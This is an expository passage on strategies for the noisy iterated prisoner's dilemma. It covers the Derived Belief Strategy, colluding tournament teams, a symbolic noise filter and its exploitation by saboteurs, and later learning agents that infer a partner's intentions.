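Ana's rules predict Ben's moves. To choose her own, she works out which plan would earn the most over the next 60 rounds if the rules stayed as they are. Write E for the most she can expect to earn from some point on, with a subscript for the latest outcome (her move first, C for cooperation and D for defection), and *p* for the probability that Ben cooperates next. Then

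E = max{ *p*(3 + E<sub>CC</sub>) + (1 − *p*)(0 + E<sub>CD</sub>), *p*(5 + E<sub>DC</sub>) + (1 − *p*)(1 + E<sub>DD</sub>) },

where each E on the right has one round fewer to go. The first expression is the value of cooperating now and the second the value of defecting. Listing every possible future would be hopeless, since there are more than a billion after 15 rounds. But Ana's rules depend only on the latest outcome, so she can start from the last round and work backwards, calculating just four numbers for each round.

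If Ben plays tit for tat and one round is left, Ana does best to defect, which earns 5 if Ben is about to cooperate and 1 if he is about to defect. With two rounds left and Ben about to cooperate, cooperating earns 3 + 5 = 8 and defecting earns 5 + 1 = 6. With three left the totals are 11 and 10, and with four they are 14 and 13. Cooperating stays one point ahead when more rounds are left, and it is two points ahead if Ben is about to defect. Au and Nau also assign a value to the final outcome, which changes the totals but not Ana's choice. Since Ana always plans as if 60 rounds remained, she never reaches the last round of her plan, and she cooperates with a tit-for-tat player whatever has just happened. If her rules say that Ben always defects, defecting is better by one point each round. The detector doesn't depend on this search, so a noise filter for other people's programs can use the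 detector alone.

Ana's search cannot reveal that a partner would cooperate whatever she did, because she never defects just to see how Ben would respond. Au and Nau thought such experiments risky in a game full of adaptive partners, and the game too short for them to be worthwhile. Ana therefore goes on assuming that even an unconditional cooperator would punish a defection. Au (2006), in *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance*, found that she earned much less from such a partner than a player who never forgives, because that player begins exploiting the partner after the first accident.

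### Third place

The table gives average points per 200-round game for some of the programs in the noisy category.

| Rank | Program | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BWIN, the master of a colluding team | 433.8 |
| 2 | IMM01, the master of another team | 414.1 |
| 3 | Best version of the Derived Belief Strategy | 408.0 |
| 10 | Best entry by anyone else outside the teams | 397.2 |
| 30 | Tit for two tats | 388.4 |
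| 33 | Tit for tat | 388.2 |

Au and Nau entered nine versions with different settings. All nine finished in the top 25 and seven in the top ten, which suggests that the exact thresholds did not matter much. Related entries can also raise one another's scores by cooperating well. Au checked for this by removing the games of up to 18 of the pair's 20 programs. The remaining scores mostly fell, but the best version lost less than several of its rivals did.

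The Derived Belief Strategy outscored tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, because it cooperated less often with partners who defected. Against the 105 programs outside the colluding teams, both strategies reached mutual cooperation in about 55 per cent of rounds, compared with 33 per cent for tit for tat, so simple patience achieved as much mutual cooperation as the detector did. But tit for two tats cooperated with a defecting partner in 20 per cent of rounds, and the Derived Belief Strategy in only 15 per cent. Calculated from the four outcome shares that Au and Nau report, the average scores are about 2.46 points a round for the Derived Belief Strategy, 2.34 for tit for two tats and 2.26 for tit for tat.

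### The colluding teams

Each entrant could submit up to 20 programs, and three entrants each used all 20 to build a team of one master and 19 slaves. Team members recognised each other by playing a prearranged sequence of moves at the start of a game. After that, the master defected and the slave cooperated, so the master collected 5 points a round. Slaves defected against everyone outside the team to keep other scores down. Slany and Kienreich report in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the call for entries explicitly allowed strategies that worked together. Kienreich had entered one of the three teams, CosaNostra, in which the master was called the Godfather and the slaves were called Hitmen.

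The slaves gave up points so that their masters could win. Averaged over all its members, BWIN's team scored 379.9 and IMM01's team 351.7, both below plain tit for tat. Au then asked how large a team had to be to win. He dropped some slaves from each team, recalculated everyone's average without their games, and repeated this with 100 random selections for each number dropped. For every slave removed from each team, the Derived Belief Strategy gained 3.9 points on average and BWIN only 0.33. The Derived Belief Strategy passed IMM01 once each team had lost three slaves, and BWIN once each had lost nine. The Derived Belief Strategy would have come first if the teams had had ten programs or fewer. Au was judging his own entry, but the method is fair because removing some games doesn't change the results of the others.

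When programs outside the teams played each other, they both cooperated in 31 per cent of rounds and both defected in another 31 per cent. In the competition as a whole, mutual cooperation fell to 13 per cent of rounds and mutual defection made up 55 per cent. The slaves lowered the overall cooperation figure through their own games, in which they defected against almost everyone. They did not make outsiders cooperate less with one another, since every game started afresh.

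A better detector would not have helped the Derived Belief Strategy win. The best play against a constant defector at this noise level is to defect every time, which earns about 258 points a game: 162 from mutual defection, 90 from rounds in which only the defector slips and cooperates, and 6 from rounds in which both slip. The strategy's scores against the slaves clustered around 260. It recognised them as defectors and did as well against them as any strategy could. It lost the tournament because of the games between the masters and their slaves, which it could not affect by judging its own partners' moves more accurately. The organisers could have affected those games by limiting the number of entries.

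Accidental errors also hurt the colluders. A Hitman gave up on its partner at the first move that didn't fit the team's code, and at a 10 per cent noise level an error affects at least one of two players in nearly one round in five. The CosaNostra master defected against a cooperating slave in only 10 per cent of their rounds together, compared with 64 per cent for BWIN and 47 per cent for IMM01. In 77 per cent of the CosaNostra rounds, both players defected. CosaNostra won the category without noise that year. Slany and Kienreich think that a little error correction would have made their code robust, so a remedy for accidents can serve saboteurs as well as honest partners.

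The organisers did run a separate league, without noise, in which each team could enter only one program. Such a limit is hard to enforce. Slany and Kienreich had already slipped extra team members into the competition under the name of an invented Romanian student, and nobody noticed. They also suspected a hidden team in the single-entry league, because some of the lowest-scoring programs seemed to let the winner exploit them after a particular run of moves. But the same programs behaved the same way towards Slany and Kienreich's own entry, which had no such arrangement, so the two decided that their suspicion was most likely wrong.

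They also proved that no procedure can decide in general whether two programs collude, even from their source code. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved has no general solution. The result matters less to a tournament because the proof covers programs that may run for ever, while an organiser can watch all 200 rounds. The proof also counts as collusion any sufficiently long stretch in which one program defects while the other cooperates, which would include a constant defector playing an unconditional cooperator even if the two were entered independently. In practice, the difficulty is that an organiser cannot tell from the moves whether two entrants made an agreement.

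### A partner who knows the threshold

The detector can also fail inside a single game. Au and Nau concede that it cannot recognise what they call a hypocrite, a partner who plays like tit for tat but occasionally defects without provocation, because such defections look just like noise. They considered letting players talk to each other, but believe no protocol can reliably identify accidental moves unless the players fully trust one another. They also suggest, as future work, that an agent might learn a malicious third party's plans by counter-espionage and use them in the detector.

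The published rules of the Derived Belief Strategy allow more than occasional cheating. A single move that fits the expected pattern clears the count of violations, so a partner who knows the threshold can defect four times after mutual cooperation, cooperating once after each defection. One more cooperation then clears the count, and the partner can start again. Without accidental errors, the partner scores 35 points in each nine-round cycle, or 3.9 a round, and the Derived Belief Strategy scores 15, or 1.7 a round. The partner defects in 44 per cent of rounds without pushing the count over the threshold. In a noisy game this would work less well, because accidental errors would sometimes push the count over.

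Nobody could have prepared this attack in 2005, because the rules were not public. Cruder exploitation seems to have failed. Mod, a program that often earned more than steady cooperation would have, did poorly against the Derived Belief Strategy. Au guesses that his program sometimes refused to cooperate with exploiters.

A player that compared Ben's overall defection rate with the noise level would quickly notice the nine-round trick. Au and Nau thought a proper statistical test would work better than their count, and a later strategy uses one.

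### Later tournaments

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, entered the Derived Belief Strategy against 175 others, including several that they had trained by machine learning to win such tournaments, and repeated the tournament 50,000 times. With 5 per cent of moves flipped, the Derived Belief Strategy came first with an average of 2.573 points a round, ahead of a small neural network trained in noisy play, which averaged 2.534. It won at least three quarters of the repeats. It scored about 2 per cent more than the third-placed program, a trained machine with 16 internal states that averaged 2.515, but took six times as long to run.

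Without noise it came 12th, behind eleven trained strategies but ahead of every other human-designed one. Harper and colleagues found that, with its default settings, it did not win at 1 per cent noise. One of those settings is the amount of noise to expect, so it might have done better if that setting had matched the actual level.

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, also varied the opponents, drawing them at random from a collection of 195 strategies, and varied the length of the games. In about 1,150 tournaments with noise levels up to 10 per cent, the Derived Belief Strategy's median rank was first, so it won at least half of those it entered. That is good evidence that its success doesn't depend on one particular set of opponents. They found no single strategy that did well in all types of tournament, with and without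 noise and with fixed and uncertain endings.

Hutter (2023), in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, built a strategy that starts out forgiving and changes its approach if the partner proves exploitable or hostile. In the forgiving phase it plays tit for tat for a few rounds and then runs a statistical test. Let *N* be the number of times the player has cooperated and *n* the number of times the partner answered with a defection. The player keeps cooperating as long as

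(*n* − ε*N*) / max{1, √(ε(1 − ε)*N*)} < 2,

that is, as long as the defections do not exceed what noise would produce by two standard deviations or more. At ε = 0.05, it forgives up to 9 defections in 100 rounds and up to 543 in 10,000. Noise alone would account for 5 and 500. The share of rounds in which a hypocrite can cheat unnoticed therefore falls from about 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and it continues to shrink as the game goes on.

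Meanwhile the player records how often the partner cooperates in each of the four situations. If the best reply to this record is expected to score significantly more than forgiveness has, the player switches to it. Hutter uses plain averages, without firm rules or suspect moves, and this part of the strategy alone still outscored the Derived Belief Strategy, which weakens Au and Nau's case against averages. Hutter's averages reach back about a hundred rounds, so one accident hardly changes them, while Au and Nau's gave most of the weight to the last few rounds.

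The combined strategy beat every earlier strategy that Hutter compared it with at noise levels of 0, 1, 5 and 10 per cent, when each played the same 239 opponents. The Derived Belief Strategy was the best of the older strategies at 1 per cent too, where Harper and colleagues had not seen it win. The two findings can both be right, because Hutter compared only a selection of prominent strategies and used longer games.

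Hutter also tested strategies against copies of themselves, which matters if one owner deploys many instances of an agent or if others imitate a successful one. At 5 per cent noise, over 1,000 rounds, two copies of the Derived Belief Strategy stopped cooperating. Each learned that the other was forgiving, concluded that it could defect safely, and then learned that the other was defecting. In 2005, though, Au had found that versions of the program earned about 580 points a game against each other, out of 600 for unbroken cooperation. The results may differ because the 2005 games were shorter and the version that Hutter describes looks 5 rounds ahead instead of 60. They may also differ because Hutter's players see their own accidental defections, and a player who sees them go unpunished can learn to defect on purpose. In 2005 Ana could not see hers.

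Hutter's own strategy had the same fault at first. Two more rules fixed it by returning the player to forgiveness if its adapted play earns significantly less than forgiveness did, or if the partner is averaging significantly more than 3 points a round. The repaired version scores slightly lower against the 239 opponents but still beats the Derived Belief Strategy at every noise level tested. It needs to know the noise level or estimate it by comparing its intended moves with its actual moves, which no player in the 2005 competition could have done.

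## A noise filter placed around 37 existing programs

In *Symbolic Noise Detection in the Noisy Iterated Chicken Game* (2007), Au, Kraus and Nau put a simplified version of the Derived Belief Strategy's noise detector around other people's programs. Their wrapper, the Naïve Symbolic Noise Filter, reads the partner's moves before the wrapped program does and reverses any that look like errors. In the notation introduced earlier, it is an *f* that edits the history and leaves the program's own moves unchanged.

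Au and colleagues meant the filter to be general. It can be placed around a player's existing program, whereas generous tit for tat, contrite tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift are complete strategies that a player has to adopt in place of its own. They wrote that they knew of "no other general procedure that can handle noise efficiently in such games", meaning repeated games with two players and two actions each. Within that class, the filter works without using the payoffs, the noise level or the internals of the program it protects. A year later, Au (2008) wrote more cautiously in *Synthesis of Strategies for Non-Zero-Sum Repeated Games* that there were few general techniques for handling errors between agents, whether noise or malicious third parties caused them.

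Later work has not clearly changed the picture. Hutter's strategy is only for the prisoner's dilemma. Machine training is more general because it can be repeated for any game, but the results vary. One of the programs that Harper and colleagues trained in noisy play did worse than a version of tit for tat that defects for good after two defections in a row. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built an agent for two players and two actions that has to know the noise level. The closest rival is a smoothing filter, which gives the program a running average of the partner's moves. *Body-Reservoir Governance in Repeated Games* (2026) reports that such a filter made tit for tat's play up to 158 times less variable, but that play then took 200 steps to recover from a disturbance. Smoothing does not distinguish an accident from a change of mind, so it slows the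 response to both.

### How the filter works

Suppose Ana is any program at all, and the filter stands between her and Ben. It keeps two histories. The recorded history contains Ana's choices and Ben's moves as they arrived. The filtered history contains the corrections as well, and it is the only one Ana sees. After each round the filter does the following:

1. It takes the pair of moves from the round before. Say both players cooperated.
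2. It searches backwards through the recorded history for earlier rounds with the same pair, and notes what Ben did next each time.
3. If Ben did the same thing after the three most recent of these, that is the rule. If his moves differed, or there are fewer than three, there is no rule and his latest move passes unchanged.
4. If there is a rule and Ben's latest move breaks it, the filter writes the opposite move into the filtered history.

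Au and colleagues call the filter naïve because it decides immediately. The Derived Belief Strategy waited to see whether a surprise persisted, but a wrapper that did the same would have to adjust the program's decisions whenever it detected a change in Ben's behaviour.

Because the search runs over the recorded history, one surprise switches the rule off until Ben has behaved consistently three more times in the same situation. If Ben starts defecting constantly after a long spell of cooperation, the filter usually hides only his first defection. If the search ran over the filtered history instead, every correction would count as new evidence for the rule, and Ana would never find out that Ben had changed.

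The drawback is that errors switch rules off too. At a noise level of 10 per cent, three of Ben's moves in a row arrive unflipped only 73 per cent of the time, even if he always means to cooperate. The filter therefore has no rule to apply in about a quarter of the rounds.

(One line of the published pseudo-code, read literally, discards all earlier corrections whenever a move passes unchanged. This is presumably a slip, since it contradicts the description in the text. It makes no difference to tit for tat, which looks only at the last move.)

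### Ten rounds of tit for tat

Au and colleagues illustrate the filter with two tit-for-tat players. In the version below, errors flip Ben's move in round 4 and Ana's in round 8, both marked with asterisks. C is cooperation and D is defection. Two earlier cases are enough to make a rule in this example, whereas the experiments used three.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
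| Ben, no filter | C | C | C | D* | C | D | C | D | D | D |
| Ana, no filter | C | C | C | C | D | C | D | D* | D | D |
| Ben, when Ana has the filter | C | C | C | D* | C | C | C | C | D | C |
| Ana, with the filter | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | D* | C | C |

Without the filter, the first error starts alternating retaliation and the second turns it into mutual defection. With the filter, Ana sees Ben's defection in round 4 as cooperation and keeps cooperating. In round 8 her own move flips to defection without her knowledge, and Ben retaliates in round 9. The filter shows Ana this move as cooperation too, so she keeps cooperating and Ben does the same in round 10. At the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, Ana scores 26 points over the ten rounds instead of 22, and Ben, who has no filter, scores 31 instead of 22.

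The change in round 9 was a false correction because it reversed a move that the partner intended. It did no harm here, and the Derived Belief Strategy similarly benefited from mistaking retaliation for an accident.

### Two student tournaments

Au and colleagues also tested the method in two games other than the prisoner's dilemma. In the Chicken Game, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, but if neither swerves, both do very badly. In the Battle of the Sexes, a husband and wife want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other opera. In both games, a player cooperates by giving way and defects by refusing to.

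| | Chicken Game | Battle of the Sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 each | 0 each |
| One cooperates, the other defects | 3 for the cooperator, 5 for the defector | 1 for the cooperator, 2 for the defector |
| Both defect | 0 each | 0 each |

The 37 students of an advanced AI class each wrote one program per game. They knew that errors would flip 10 per cent of moves and that a game would last at least 50 rounds, but not that it would last 300. As in the 2005 competition, a program had no information about its own errors or its score.

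Each program first played 1,000 games against every program in the class, including itself. Au and colleagues then put the filter around one program at a time and repeated its games against the unfiltered field. The experiment therefore measures what a filter does for the only player who has one. These averages are per game:

| | Chicken Game | Battle of the Sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the filter had a rule | 189 of 300 | 173 of 300 |
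| Correct predictions | 96% | 93% |
| Moves changed | 25.4 | 27.1 |
| Correct changes | 71% | 59% |
| False corrections | 7.4 | 11.1 |
| Average normalised score without the filter | 0.7407 | 0.4834 |
| Average normalised score with the filter | 0.7475 | 0.4869 |

About 30 of the partner's moves flipped in each game, and the filter repaired 18 of them in Chicken and 16 in the Battle of the Sexes. Au treats each false correction as a new error and subtracts it from the repairs. By this count, the filter reduced the noise level from 10 per cent to 6.4 per cent in Chicken and 8.3 per cent in the Battle of the Sexes.

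The normalised score, which is a program's score divided by the highest possible score, rose by only 0.0068 in one game and 0.0035 in the other. That is about 10 points out of a possible 1,500 and 2 points out of a possible 600. Because the programs' scores lay close together, these small gains still raised a program almost two places in the Chicken ranking, but only half a place in the other.

### Accurate predictions and false corrections

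The filter's predictions were 96 per cent accurate, but its corrections were only 71 per cent accurate. It corrects a move only when the move that arrives differs from its prediction, and wrong predictions make up a much larger share of those rounds than of all rounds with a prediction. A prediction counts as correct if Ben meant to make the expected move, whether or not an error then flipped it. In an average game of Chicken the filter made 189 predictions, and in 163 of those rounds Ben meant to make the expected move and it arrived safely, so there was nothing to correct. In 18 of the other 26 rounds an error had flipped Ben's move, so the correction was right. In 7 he had really changed what he was doing, so the correction was wrong. In about one he had changed but an error had flipped his move back to the expected one, so the filter did not act.

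If ε is the noise level and *d* is the chance that Ben deliberately departs from a rule, the share of corrections that are right is

ε(1 − *d*) / [ε(1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − ε)].

With ε = 0.1, 71 per cent of corrections are right when *d* is 4.3 per cent and 59 per cent when *d* is 7.1 per cent, as in the two tournaments. If the noise level were 1 per cent and Ben departed from his rules as often as the partners did in Chicken, only 18 per cent of corrections would be right, and the filter would introduce more errors than it removed. The two are equal when *d* equals ε. Ben would probably depart from his rules less often in a game with less noise, because some of his changes are reactions to errors, so the 18 per cent is pessimistic. Still, the filter is useful only where partners break their habits less often than noise flips their moves, and in a game without noise every correction is false.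 Anyone deciding whether to install the filter therefore needs to know the noise level, even though the filter can run without it.

### Which programs gained

Most programs scored higher with the filter, but about half of those in the Battle of the Sexes gained nothing or lost, and the ones that had originally scored well tended to benefit least. Au and colleagues' explanation is that the best programs in both games defected often, whatever the partner did. Noise in the partner's moves hardly affects a program that responds little to them, so the filter has little to correct. Weaker programs often tried to settle into a pattern with the partner, such as sharing the points equally, and errors easily disrupted these patterns.

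The payoffs also affect how predictable a partner is. If Ana insists in Chicken, Ben gets 3 points for giving way and 0 for resisting, so he soon gives way every time, and if he then resists, it is probably an error. In the Battle of the Sexes, he gets 1 point for giving way and 0 for resisting, so he loses only 1 point by resisting. After a round in which only one player insisted, the player who had given way switched to insisting 3 per cent of the time in Chicken and 13 per cent in the Battle of the Sexes. The filter misclassified many of these protests as errors.

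Programs that received more accurate corrections from the filter did not reliably gain more from it. One likely reason is that an accurate correction makes no difference to a program that would have defected anyway, while a false correction can help, as in round 9 of the example.

The averages also leave out what happened to the partners. In Chicken, the share of rounds in which both players chose to cooperate fell from 38 to 33 per cent when one of them had the filter. The share in which the filtered program defected and its partner cooperated rose from 30 to 36 per cent. Applying 10 per cent noise to the full set of choices gives the filtered programs 3.74 points a round instead of 3.70, which agrees with the published scores. It gives their partners 3.63 instead of 3.70, a loss about twice as large as the filtered programs' gain. Perhaps a program that would have backed down when Ben briefly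 resisted kept insisting because the filter had hidden his resistance. In the Battle of the Sexes, however, the filtered programs gave way to an insisting partner more often, there were fewer clashes, and the partners gained more than the filtered programs did.

Au thought the method would do better in the prisoner's dilemma, where players stay cooperative because they expect retaliation. That is plausible, but even there, whether players stay cooperative depends on what they are trying to do. For one prisoner's dilemma tournament, Au told students that the best program exploited the clear behaviour of others, and encouraged them to find ways to beat it. Many submitted programs with little or no clear behaviour, in which a filter of this kind can find few rules. Au and colleagues expected the same difficulty in chess or rock-paper-scissors, where players have good reason to be unpredictable.

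### When the habit is a feud

The filter preserves any stable pattern, including a bad one. Suppose Ana plays tit for tat with the filter, Ben plays it without, and an error flips Ben's move in round 2. The filter has no rules yet, so Ana retaliates and a feud begins. By round 10 the feud has lasted long enough for the filter to derive two rules from it. Ben defects after a round in which only Ana defected, and he cooperates after a round in which only he defected.

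Suppose an error turns one of Ben's defections into cooperation. Between two ordinary tit-for-tat players, this would end the feud. Here the filter changes the cooperation back into a defection, Ana defects in reply, and the feud continues. If an error flips Ana's defection instead, Ben answers with cooperation, which the filter also reverses. If Ben cooperated on purpose, as a generous player sometimes would, Ana would not see his first cooperative move. She would see a second if it came soon enough, because the first would have switched the rule off.

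A malicious third party could exploit this by flipping one move in round 2. The flip starts the feud, and the filter then blocks the next chance error that would have ended it.

### A partner who knows the filter

Of the four tests of generality, the filter does worst on the one with a saboteur who knows how it works. Suppose there is no noise, Ana plays tit for tat with the filter, and Ben defects every fifth round and otherwise cooperates.

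By the end of round 4, Ben has cooperated three times after mutual cooperation, which is enough to establish a rule. His defection in round 5 breaks the rule, so the filter reports it to Ana as a cooperation, and she cooperates in round 6. The defection also switches the rule off, but Ben restores it by cooperating after mutual cooperation in rounds 7, 8 and 9, before he defects again in round 10. In every five rounds he earns 4 × 3 + 5 = 17 points and Ana earns 12, or 3.4 and 2.4 a round.

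Without the filter, the same behaviour would earn Ben less than honest cooperation, because Ana's tit for tat would answer each defection with one of her own and both would average 2.8. The filter removes the retaliation that would deter him. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) uses the word "rival" for a strategy meant to earn at least as much as its partner whatever the partner does, and counts tit for tat as one when nobody makes errors. With the filter, tit for tat falls behind by a point every round.

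Ben can do slightly better still. Once he has cooperated right after each of three single defections, the filter also has a rule for the round after a defection, so it treats a second consecutive defection as noise. If he repeats a cycle of one double defection and two single ones, with four cooperations after each, he defects in 4 rounds out of 16. He then averages 3.5 points and Ana 2.25.

Noise would spoil some of these attempts. At a noise level of 10 per cent, all four cooperations between two defections arrive unflipped only 66 per cent of the time. Ana could also require more evidence before accepting a rule. If she required ten cases, the simple trick would work only once every twelve rounds, and she would lose 0.25 points a round instead of 0.6. But at 10 per cent noise, ten moves in a row arrive unflipped only 35 per cent of the time, so the filter would miss most of the honest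 errors it is meant to repair.

In Au's experience, very few programs tried occasional defections of this kind. He suggests that the few points gained may not be worth the risk of provoking a partner that cannot tolerate them. That makes sense for a tournament entrant that doesn't know which programs it will meet, but a partner who knows that Ana has the filter can defect occasionally without that risk.

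Counting the defections that the filter excuses would expose Ben. Over 300 rounds without noise, the filter would excuse 60 of his defections, whereas in the student tournaments it changed between 24 and 30 moves a game, depending on the program. Hutter's statistical test would stop excusing him after 40 rounds, even if it assumed a noise level of 10 per cent. A filter could use the same test to decide when to stop making corrections, but it would need to know the noise level. Au points out that agents often do not know whether there is any noise, and leaves estimating the noise level to future work.

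## An agent that infers what its partner meant

The noise filter either corrects a surprising move or lets it stand, and passes no measure of uncertainty to the program that uses its output. An agent can instead estimate the probability that its partner meant to cooperate, and update it as the game goes on. Earlier learning agents judged their partners in other ways, partly because they played games in which it is hard to tell which moves are defections.

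### Judging by actions or by results

A defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a single labelled move, but in a video game it may be a long series of moves, none of them harmful alone. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) adapted tit for tat to such games, using neural networks that learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In one of their games, Coins, two players, each assigned a colour, collect coins of both colours on a small board. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

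The agent trains against a copy of itself in two ways. When each copy is rewarded for its own points, both learn to grab every coin, and when each is rewarded for the total, both learn to leave the other's coins alone. During a real game, the agent switches between these two policies. If the partner departs from the cooperative policy, the agent simulates the game with and without the departure and adds the partner's gain to a running debit. Once the debit passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly until the partner loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again. With a higher threshold, the agent tolerates more error in its estimates, but also more cheating.

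Two such agents averaged 63 points each in Coins, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators and 2 for two selfish players. A stricter agent, which defected permanently once its partner made any move its own cooperative policy would not have made, also scored 2. Two cooperative players can take different routes to the same coin, and the strict agent treated such differences as defection. They do not add to the debit because the partner gains nothing from them.

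Keeping a debit requires the agent to see what its partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, removed this requirement by having the agent look only at its own score. In their Fishery game, two players fish on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see across. Fish hatch on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so a player whose partner takes the young fish will find few mature ones. The agent cooperates as long as its average reward stays above

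*T* = (1 − *α*)*r*<sub>C</sub> + *αr*<sub>D</sub>,

where *r*<sub>C</sub> is what it would earn per round by cooperating with a cooperator, *r*<sub>D</sub> is what it would earn by cooperating with a defector, and *α* is its leniency, between 0 and 1.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two long-run guarantees for games in which the starting position eventually stops mattering. If the partner always cooperates, both players end up with the average reward of mutual cooperation. If the partner keeps the agent's average below *T*, the partner earns no more than it would from mutual defection. The second guarantee deters a partner that wants points but not one that wants to do damage, and they acknowledge that their strategy gives no general guarantee against agents "trying to actively destroy value". A selfish partner can also avoid punishment by keeping the agent's average just above *T*. At the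 usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs and *α* = 0.1, *T* is 2.7, so a partner can defect in almost a tenth of rounds and earn nearly 3.2 points a round.

Judging by results also takes time when results depend on luck. In a version of the video game Pong, scoring earned a player 1 point and took 2 from the other, and judging by results worked about as well as keeping a debit. Peysakhovich and Lerer then changed the loss to 20 points with a probability of one in ten, which is the same on average. In games of 1,000 steps, the agent that judged by results did 12.2 points worse against a defector than another defector would have done, while the agent that kept a debit did only 3.1 points worse. The agent that kept a debit could see that its partner was trying to score, without having to wait for the losses to occur.

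### Hidden intentions and visible moves

Mahadew and Shock returned to the prisoner's dilemma and included the partner's intention in their agent's model. The agent assumes that every round has a hidden pair of intended moves and a visible pair of executed ones, and that noise flips each intended move with probability ε. It knows what it intended and sees both executed moves, so it can recognise its own slips, which the players in the 2005 competition could not do.

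Ana does not know how Ben responds to what happens, so she learns it. For each combination of intended moves, she keeps a count of what Ben seemed to intend next. All the counts start equal, which means that she begins with no opinion. Let *p* be her estimate of the probability that Ben will mean to cooperate after a round in which both meant to. If she then sees him defect, the probability that he meant to cooperate is

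ε*p* / [ε*p* + (1 − ε)(1 − *p*)].

When two of these agents played each other at ε = 0.05, *p* reached 0.954 by round 500. At that point, a single defection had a 52 per cent chance of being an accident. Generous tit for tat would forgive it at the same rate whoever the partner was, and symbolic noise detection would have to classify it as either an error or a real move. Ana can treat it as slightly more likely to be an accident and wait for more evidence.

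Ana chooses moves by active inference, a method from theoretical neuroscience in which a plan's value depends on both the rewards it should bring and what the agent should learn from it. Unlike Au and Nau's program, Ana therefore experiments on its partners. Against tit for tat, Ana has to learn that cooperation brings cooperation in return, and the value of that information leads it to try cooperating. At ε = 0.10, Ana was soon cooperating about 90 per cent of the time. When Mahadew and Shock removed the value of information, mutual cooperation with tit for tat never exceeded 20 per cent of rounds, compared with 70 per cent for the full agent at ε = 0.10.

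### How many defections the agent will excuse

Mahadew and Shock also worked out how many defections such an agent can attribute to noise within a window of *h* rounds. They compared two explanations for a window with *k* defections. Either Ben meant to cooperate in all *h* rounds, which has a prior probability of *pʰ*, or he meant to defect in all of them. Cooperation is the likelier explanation if

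*pʰ* ε*ᵏ*(1 − ε)*ʰ⁻ᵏ* > (1 − *pʰ*)(1 − ε)*ᵏ* ε*ʰ⁻ᵏ*.

Taking logarithms and solving for *k* gives the largest number of defections that the agent will excuse:

*k*\* = ⌊ ½ ( *h* + ln[*pʰ*/(1 − *pʰ*)] / ln[(1 − ε)/ε] ) ⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

With a window of five rounds, ε = 0.05 and *p* = 0.954, *p*⁵ is 0.790. The odds that Ben meant to cooperate throughout are therefore 3.77 to 1, and the logarithm of those odds is 1.33. The logarithm of (1 − ε)/ε is ln 19, or 2.94. Half of 5 + 1.33/2.94 is 2.73, which rounds down to 2, so Ana excuses up to two defections in five rounds and infers hostility from three or more.

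Noise alone flips three or more of Ben's moves in about one of every 860 five-round windows, so a game of 5,000 rounds, which has 1,000 separate windows, should contain about one such cluster. A malicious third party could produce one at any time by flipping three of Ben's moves within a window.

The formula simplifies the agent, which plans five rounds ahead and updates its beliefs after every round instead of counting defections in a window. The formula also ignores partners who defect in only some rounds. If Ben decides afresh each round, the chance that two defections are both accidents is only 27 per cent, and Ana should excuse only one. Mahadew and Shock considered such mixed cases and concluded that they lower the threshold by at most one defection, and by none at the noise levels where cooperation survives. However, their table for this comparison lists the simple threshold as 1 at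 ε = 0.05, where the formula gives 2, so the mixed cases probably make a difference there.

A saboteur could try to exploit the threshold. If Ben deliberately defected twice in every five rounds and Ana excused him every time, he would average 3.8 points and she would average 1.8. The formula would excuse two defections in five even if *p* fell to 0.6. Ana's wider model of Ben might protect her by showing that he defects whatever she does, but Mahadew and Shock did not test a hostile partner.

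### Three partners

The agent played against tit for tat, win-stay lose-shift and a copy of itself, in 30 runs of 5,000 rounds at each of six noise levels from 0 to 25 per cent. It was compared with a baseline agent that learns and plans in the same way but treats every executed move as intended.

Mahadew and Shock report that their agent consistently outscores the baseline against tit for tat, except at the highest noise level. The advantage seems to be small. In the shorter games used to choose the agents' settings, the two agents' averages with the chosen settings never differed by more than 0.05 points a round, and at ε = 0.05 they were 2.78 and 2.77. The partner's intentions hardly matter if the best response is to cooperate anyway. A player who always cooperated would average 2.81 against tit for tat at that noise level, so the agents had little left to gain.

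Against win-stay lose-shift, both agents learned to exploit the partner as soon as there was any noise. Without noise, constant defection earns no more against this strategy than mutual cooperation does, but at ε = 0.05 it earns about 2.93 points a round, compared with 2.78 for playing win-stay lose-shift in return. Ana tends to forgive, so she took longer to discover this and scored slightly less than the baseline. The difference was small and counts against her only if the aim is to earn points. Her exploitation of a partner that was willing to cooperate is more worrying for anyone who wants agents to cooperate.

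The largest effect appeared when two of these agents played each other. Both cooperated in 80 per cent of rounds at a noise level of 5 per cent, in 60 per cent at 10 per cent, and in only 25 per cent at 15 per cent. At 15 per cent they also scored less than a pair of baseline agents, whose cooperation declined gradually. The table shows average points per round when both players use the same strategy. The last two columns are calculated from the rules of the game.

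| Noise level | Mahadew and Shock's agent | The same agent, expecting reciprocity at the start | Generous tit for tat (*q* = 1/3) | Always meaning to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.84 | 2.91 | 2.86 | 2.95 |
| 10% | 2.69 | 2.87 | 2.74 | 2.89 |
| 15% | 2.11 | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.83 |

With its usual starting beliefs, the agent did slightly worse than generous tit for tat at the two lower noise levels and much worse at the highest.

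### How correct inferences end cooperation

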